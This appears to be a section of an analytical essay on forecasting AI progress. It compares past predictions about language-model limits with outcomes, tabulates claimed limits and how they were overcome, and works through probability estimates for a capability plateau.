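If there were a lasting limit, agents' success on some kind of work would stay flat across model generations, even with more computation, better tools and fuller instructions. Agents would fail at that work in every company, including those that bear little risk and badly want to automate, while people given the same information would succeed. The hours of skilled work needed for the same output would fall for a while and then level off, leaving the same tasks to people each year. If the problem were adoption instead, agents would do the work well in realistic trials, but many employers wouldn't use them, and new companies with no old habits would need far fewer people than established ones.

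METR has found something like the first pattern on a small scale. It had agents try to improve the record in the contest Kwa used in his reply to Ruthenis, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. People need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,400, for each 1% improvement. The agents' progress was cheap at first, but each extra dollar achieved less, and somewhere below $3,000 people became the better investment. According to METR, the agents could find only certain kinds of improvement, and running them for longer added little once they had used those up.

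But that ceiling moved when the models changed, which shows that one generation of agents can stall at a point where the next does not. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress in the contest, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, from 2026, made real improvements, and METR's testers judged about 70% of the best models' changes good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept. OpenAI's success rate on delegated four-to-eight-hour tasks also more than doubled in seven months.

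A lasting limit is most likely to appear in judgement, because feedback is slow and reinforcement learning has less to work with. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Yet even in judgement, models went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it within a year. A fixed limit wouldn't produce that rise, though a few graded designs are not enough to establish a trend.

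## How forecasters should weigh claims of architectural limits

Some limits on language models disappear with the next generation and others last for years, and nobody can reliably tell them apart in advance. A forecaster can at least check how earlier predictions turned out, including predictions by people who saw no limit.

### Forecasts made since 2025

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He had made some of the forecasts himself on LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who make precise, checkable forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). "Superforecasters" in the table are people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

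| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
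| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's first two forecasts were too low, but most other people's were even lower. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

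Todd blames two mistakes for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who expects two more points every six months will predict 8% a year later, but another two doublings would give 16%.

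The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the survey. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

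The survey shows that people who know a lot about what AI can't yet do may have little idea when that will change. This evidence does not refute the plateau argument by itself, since good assistants can earn $100 billion a year, and Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment by now.

### How Ruthenis and Lunt have done

Ruthenis's forecasts have no single deadline, while Lunt's run to the end of 2027. The table shows the ones that are easiest to check.

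| Forecaster | Prediction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis | AI will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Failed, but only by about nine months |
| Ruthenis | GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring nothing that changes the picture | Failed |
| Ruthenis | Longer chains of thought won't solve mathematics | Failed for many famous problems |
| Ruthenis | Reports of AI making innovations will prove misleading | Right about the Erdős claims of 2025, wrong about 2026 |
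| Ruthenis | Reinforcement learning won't help much where answers are hard to check | Open |
| Ruthenis | Language models will still be tools in the 2030s | Open |
| Lunt | AI will beat many video games it hasn't played before | Borne out for small games |
| Lunt | AI will make no important scientific breakthrough except by accident | Failed in mathematics |
| Lunt | People will broadly agree that language models are plateauing | Failing so far |
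| Lunt | AI won't substantially speed up software projects | Failing at AI companies, unclear elsewhere |
| Lunt | AI won't fully automate AI research | Holding |
| Lunt | AI will take many jobs in only a few fields | Holding |

The first row is odd because Ruthenis, a sceptic, expected models to beat FrontierMath sooner than they did. He thought the benchmark wasn't very difficult and that beating it would mean little. The second row is a little unfair to him. He was writing about models with vastly more pretraining than GPT-4, and OpenAI's pretraining loss did stay nearly flat until GPT-5.2, but he was wrong to expect little from everything besides pretraining.

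In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis expected any remaining doubts about his view to disappear by the end of 2025. But in February, Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since." Karpathy also praised their coherence on long tasks, where Ruthenis had said they broke down.

Ruthenis published several more posts on the same forum up to late September 2025, and none of their titles mentions retracting or rescoring the forecast. By then he was working on a research plan to build world models separately from language models, which fits his belief that AGI will come from another approach. Lunt still stood by the forecast in January 2026.

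Most of the predictions still holding in *My AI Predictions for 2027* are that some large change won't happen within about two years. Someone who expected full automation in 2035 would have made them too. The failed predictions are better evidence about Lunt's theory that language models can't think deeply, because they followed from it.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton's error was mostly about premise (2), what the job requires. Reading images well wasn't enough to replace radiologists, because they also advise other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

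Company leaders have missed dates as well. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly scorecard, marked the first as mostly false and the second as false in the relevant sense. Claude did write over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, about 18 months after Amodei spoke, but that figure covers one AI company rather than the whole software industry.

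Most of the predictions about 2025 on that scorecard overestimated AI, the reverse of what Todd found. The difference probably comes from who made the forecasts. According to the scorecard, people who volunteer bold claims about the next year tend to expect a lot. LEAP asks everyone on its panel the same questions, including members who expect nothing dramatic.

Sceptics also have a good record of predicting whether a current fault will last another year. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. *2025 in AI predictions* also scores one of these as correct, his prediction that no system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus was also right that models would stay unreliable for a year, but he was wrong about what they couldn't do in mathematics.

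### Doubting scaling is not predicting a plateau

Sceptics often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This supports only part of the plateau argument. Respondents who gave that answer could still expect a new approach to arrive within five years. They could also expect current approaches to replace most accountants, since AGI usually means a wider range of abilities than any one job needs.

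Chollet held roughly this view in 2019. He was right that making basic models bigger wouldn't solve his puzzles, but a forecaster who inferred that language models wouldn't solve them would have been wrong five years later. Whether written reasoning counts as scaling or as a new approach depends partly on how those terms are defined, and employers care about the result either way.

### The cases compared

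The next table compares nine limits by the year each was announced or reported and the time until it was at least partly overcome.

| Limit claimed | System | Proved or measured | What overcame it | Time | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a new verb in known patterns (2017) | Recurrent networks | Measured | Practice on many small invented languages | 6 years | Longer outputs, new sentence structures |
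| Unfamiliar grid puzzles (2019) and games (2026) | Basic models, then reasoning models | Measured | Written reasoning, and software that keeps it | 5 years, then 6 months | Lower scores when the reasoning is lost |
| Reversing a learned fact (2023) | Models trained on new facts | Measured | Changes to the training data | About a year, in part | Updating what follows from a fact |
| Long arithmetic and puzzles (2023) | Models without tools | Measured | Running code, voting, better training | About 2 years, in part | Errors on long problems without tools |
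| Composing two long lists of facts (2024) | One transformer layer | Proved | A second layer, or written steps | None, since both already existed | Long serial work in one forward pass |
| Gains from pretraining (2024) | OpenAI's base models | Reported, later measured | Renewed scaling, better methods and data | About 16 months | Whether the faster pace lasts |
| New mathematics (2025) | Reasoning models | Argued from examples | Newer models, more computation per problem | About 14 months | Building new theories, clear explanations |
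| Long software projects (2025) | Agents | Observed in use | Newer models | About 18 months, in part | Work that needs judgement |
| Learning on the job (2025) | Released models | Observed in use | Nothing yet, though notes help | 18 months so far | Most of it |

The one proof remains correct, but it covers a single layer, which nobody uses by itself. The measurements, which covered systems people did use, have gone out of date. Forecasters would like a proved limit on the systems employers use, but no such result exists.

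The last column also needs care, because a remaining limit may matter less for jobs than it appears. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) observes that people still set the agenda, suggest the first strategies and interpret the results. But some of the November results it describes came from a 16-year-old who ran her own AI pipeline on a laptop. If the human part of the work no longer requires a professor, AI has replaced much of the professor's skill even though a person is still in charge.

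### Why this record may mislead

Eight of the nine limits have been at least partly overcome, but this record overstates how often such claims are wrong, because refuted claims are more likely to become well known. People retell "Experts said it was impossible", but few write about a sceptic who correctly said in 2024 that models would still make things up in 2026. If, at a guess, a refuted claim is four times as likely as a correct one to become well known, the ratio of eight to one among well-known claims would correspond to a true ratio of two to one, and about a third of all claims would have been correct.

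Companies also have a reason to train for a puzzle once it becomes a symbol of what AI can't do, and success on it may not carry over to less publicized tasks. Announcements also tend to feature the successes. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the 372 results OpenAI released in October came from about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372, or about 234, as fully solved, which is roughly 6% of the problems the model tried. Solving 234 open problems is remarkable, but anyone who saw only the list of solutions would overestimate the model's chance of solving the next one.

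Valuable work attracts effort too, which weakens this objection. A company that can automate accountancy will earn far more than one that tops a puzzle leaderboard. But developers can score attempts at some tasks more easily than others, so the objection is much stronger for work that needs judgement than for work with a clear right answer.

Trends also end. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, gives the example of the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1% in 1958. It grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, to about 4%, and someone who extended the trend would have expected a base on the moon. Within about five years the share had halved, and it never recovered. The programme shrank because it cost too much and didn't pay for itself, not because it had reached a physical limit.

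AI progress could level off for the same reason, even if transformers can do everything a skilled person can. A commenter under *A Bear Case* expected scaling to slow sometime between about 2028 and 2034 because each further step costs so much more, and therefore thought a transformative advance was more likely before 2030 than after. The comparison with NASA isn't exact, because AI companies have much more revenue than NASA did, but their costs are also growing quickly.

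### Multiplying the premises

The plateau argument needs all three of its premises, so a forecaster can estimate each one and multiply. Let X be staying on course through a long and unfamiliar project, let the system be an agent with tools, and let the date be around 2032. The numbers here are illustrative:

- the architecture can't do X: 0.5
- replacing skilled people requires X, if the architecture can't do it: 0.5
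- nothing supplies X by the date, if both of the above are true: 0.3

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.075$$

So a person who gives each of the first two premises a 50% chance should give the whole argument a probability of 7.5%. Ruthenis expressed 80% confidence in his overall picture. To reach that figure from this argument alone, the three probabilities would have to average about 93% ($0.93^3 \approx 0.80$).

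The result isn't the probability of a plateau, because AI could also level off for lack of money or data, or because governments stop it. If those other causes have a 20% chance of producing a plateau when the argument fails, the total is

$$0.075 + 0.925 \times 0.2 = 0.26$$

Most of that 26% has nothing to do with architecture.

Lunt objected that *AI 2027* combined guesses with elaborate mathematics and that the result was still a guess. The same is true of the estimate here, and multiplying the probabilities is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree. If two people both assign 0.5 to each of the first two premises, but one assigns 0.3 to the third and the other 0.9, they will end up at 7.5% and 22.5%, and they should be arguing about how fast research moves.

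### Updating on a surprise

A result that a claim had made unlikely should lower the probability of the claim. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{limit} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{no limit} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{limit})}{P(\text{no limit})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{limit})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{no limit})}$$

Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 gave even odds that the architecture couldn't produce original ideas. They thought the chance that an AI would prove a famous conjecture using a new construction by the end of 2026 was 5% if the limit was real and 40% if it wasn't. After the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, the odds of the limit fall from 1:1 to 1:8, or from a probability of 50% to about 11%. If the probabilities of the other two premises don't change, the product of all three drops from 7.5% to about 1.7%. The total probability of a plateau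 drops much less, from 26% to about 21%, because the other causes are as likely as before.

Another sceptic may have good reason to update less. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, a 2025 forum post, gives an 80% probability to the scenario in which language models neither become AGI nor automate their own improvement. But it argues that these models could still automate formal mathematics, because they can hold far more in working memory than a person and can recall obscure, relevant theorems. If the limit applies only to work that a computer can't check, the same proof might have had a 30% chance if the limit exists and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The probability of the limit then falls only to 43%, and the product to 6.4%.

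This reply works only if someone made it before the proofs appeared, as that post did. Even then, the post is still open to challenge. It said that language models had yet to show any ability to innovate, but the strange new code in the Unique Games proof is hard to describe as recall of an obscure theorem.

### How the date changes the answer

The third premise depends on the date more than the other two. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* compares theoretical breakthroughs to events with a constant chance of happening, however long people have already waited. If the chance of finding the missing ability is $h$ each year, the chance that it is still missing after $t$ years is

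$$(1-h)^t$$

With $h = 20\%$, that is 80% after one year, 41% after four and 11% after ten. Multiplying these by 0.25 for the first two premises gives a 20% chance that the argument still holds at the end of 2027, 10% at the end of 2030 and under 3% at the end of 2036. With $h = 7\%$, those chances are 23%, 19% and 12%. The two forecasters differ by about three percentage points for 2027 but by a factor of more than four for 2036, so events next year will do little to show which of them is right.

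Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, written by someone who expects AI to go much further, defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and puts its chances at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Its reasons for later dates include a wall of some kind, a shortage of computing power from about 2028, and notes failing to make up for the lack of continual learning. It also gives a 50% chance that AI will take at least ten years longer to do half of those jobs in practice. Someone with these views would agree with Lunt about nearly everything employers will see in 2027.

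### Judging a new claim

Earlier cases suggest that forecasters should check which system a claimed limit covers and, just as importantly, how large a problem must be before the limit appears. The theorem on composing functions was about a single transformer layer, but readers applied it to chatbots. A limit that appears beyond 14,350 facts, or at 15-digit multiplication without a calculator, may never affect anyone's work.

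Next, a forecaster should look for the easiest workaround and check whether it already exists. A workaround for composition already existed, but one for Chollet's puzzles took five years to develop. A workaround that depends on quick, automatic feedback will spread to only some jobs, so a forecaster should also consider how many resources it needs and how widely it applies.

Finally, people who claim a limit should specify what would refute their claim. Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit to a specific line now, and to admit they were wrong if a model crosses it. Until about 2021, he believed that models trained to predict the next word would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. In March 2025, he listed four lines that people still drew, and thought models had partly crossed three of them. He called the fourth, that models can't generate new knowledge,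 perhaps the last barrier he could think of, but said it was hard to state formally because most new ideas apply old ones to different problems.

Even a forecast made in good faith can be vague. Cotra predicted in January that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), that forecast seemed clearly wrong by the summer, but a closer look made the answer more ambiguous. It helps to write down beforehand who will judge the outcome and how much human help is allowed.

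The claim that language models can't learn on the job is the best of those remaining, and it can pass these tests. The system is a released model with fixed weights, the size is several months of work on one project, and the workarounds are notes, long contexts and frequent retraining. A fair experiment would give an agent a job for six months, then compare it with a fresh copy that has only the notes and with a person who started on the same day. If the experienced agent improved as much as the person did, the claim would be wrong, whether the improvement came from its weights or its notes. If agents kept falling far behind people through two or three more generations of models, despite serious attempts to fix this, a forecaster should take the limit much more seriously than any of the eight that have been overcome.

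### The case for wide margins

Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote, thought language models might outdo experts at most or all economically useful thinking within three to five years. He also thought that after five years they might be cheaper and somewhat better but have changed nothing fundamental. He expected something in between, but thought it a mistake to rule out either extreme.

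Expert opinion has swung much more than progress has. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts how the first reasoning models made short timelines popular in late 2024 and early 2025, how scepticism returned later in 2025, and how in early 2026 many experts suddenly thought an intelligence explosion was imminent. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact during the nine months to spring 2026. Meanwhile, the models got a little more useful every month. A forecaster whose estimates move a long way after each product launch is probably reacting to the mood.

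People close to the work can still be surprised overnight. At a dinner in November 2026, somebody asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and the next morning he learned of Alpöge's proof.

Uncertainty about the growth rate alone can produce a wide range of forecasts. If the 50% time horizon was one work week in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 18 work weeks by the end of 2027. If it returns to doubling every seven months, it will reach a little over four. These forecasts differ by a factor of four after 15 months, even though both assume there is no limit.
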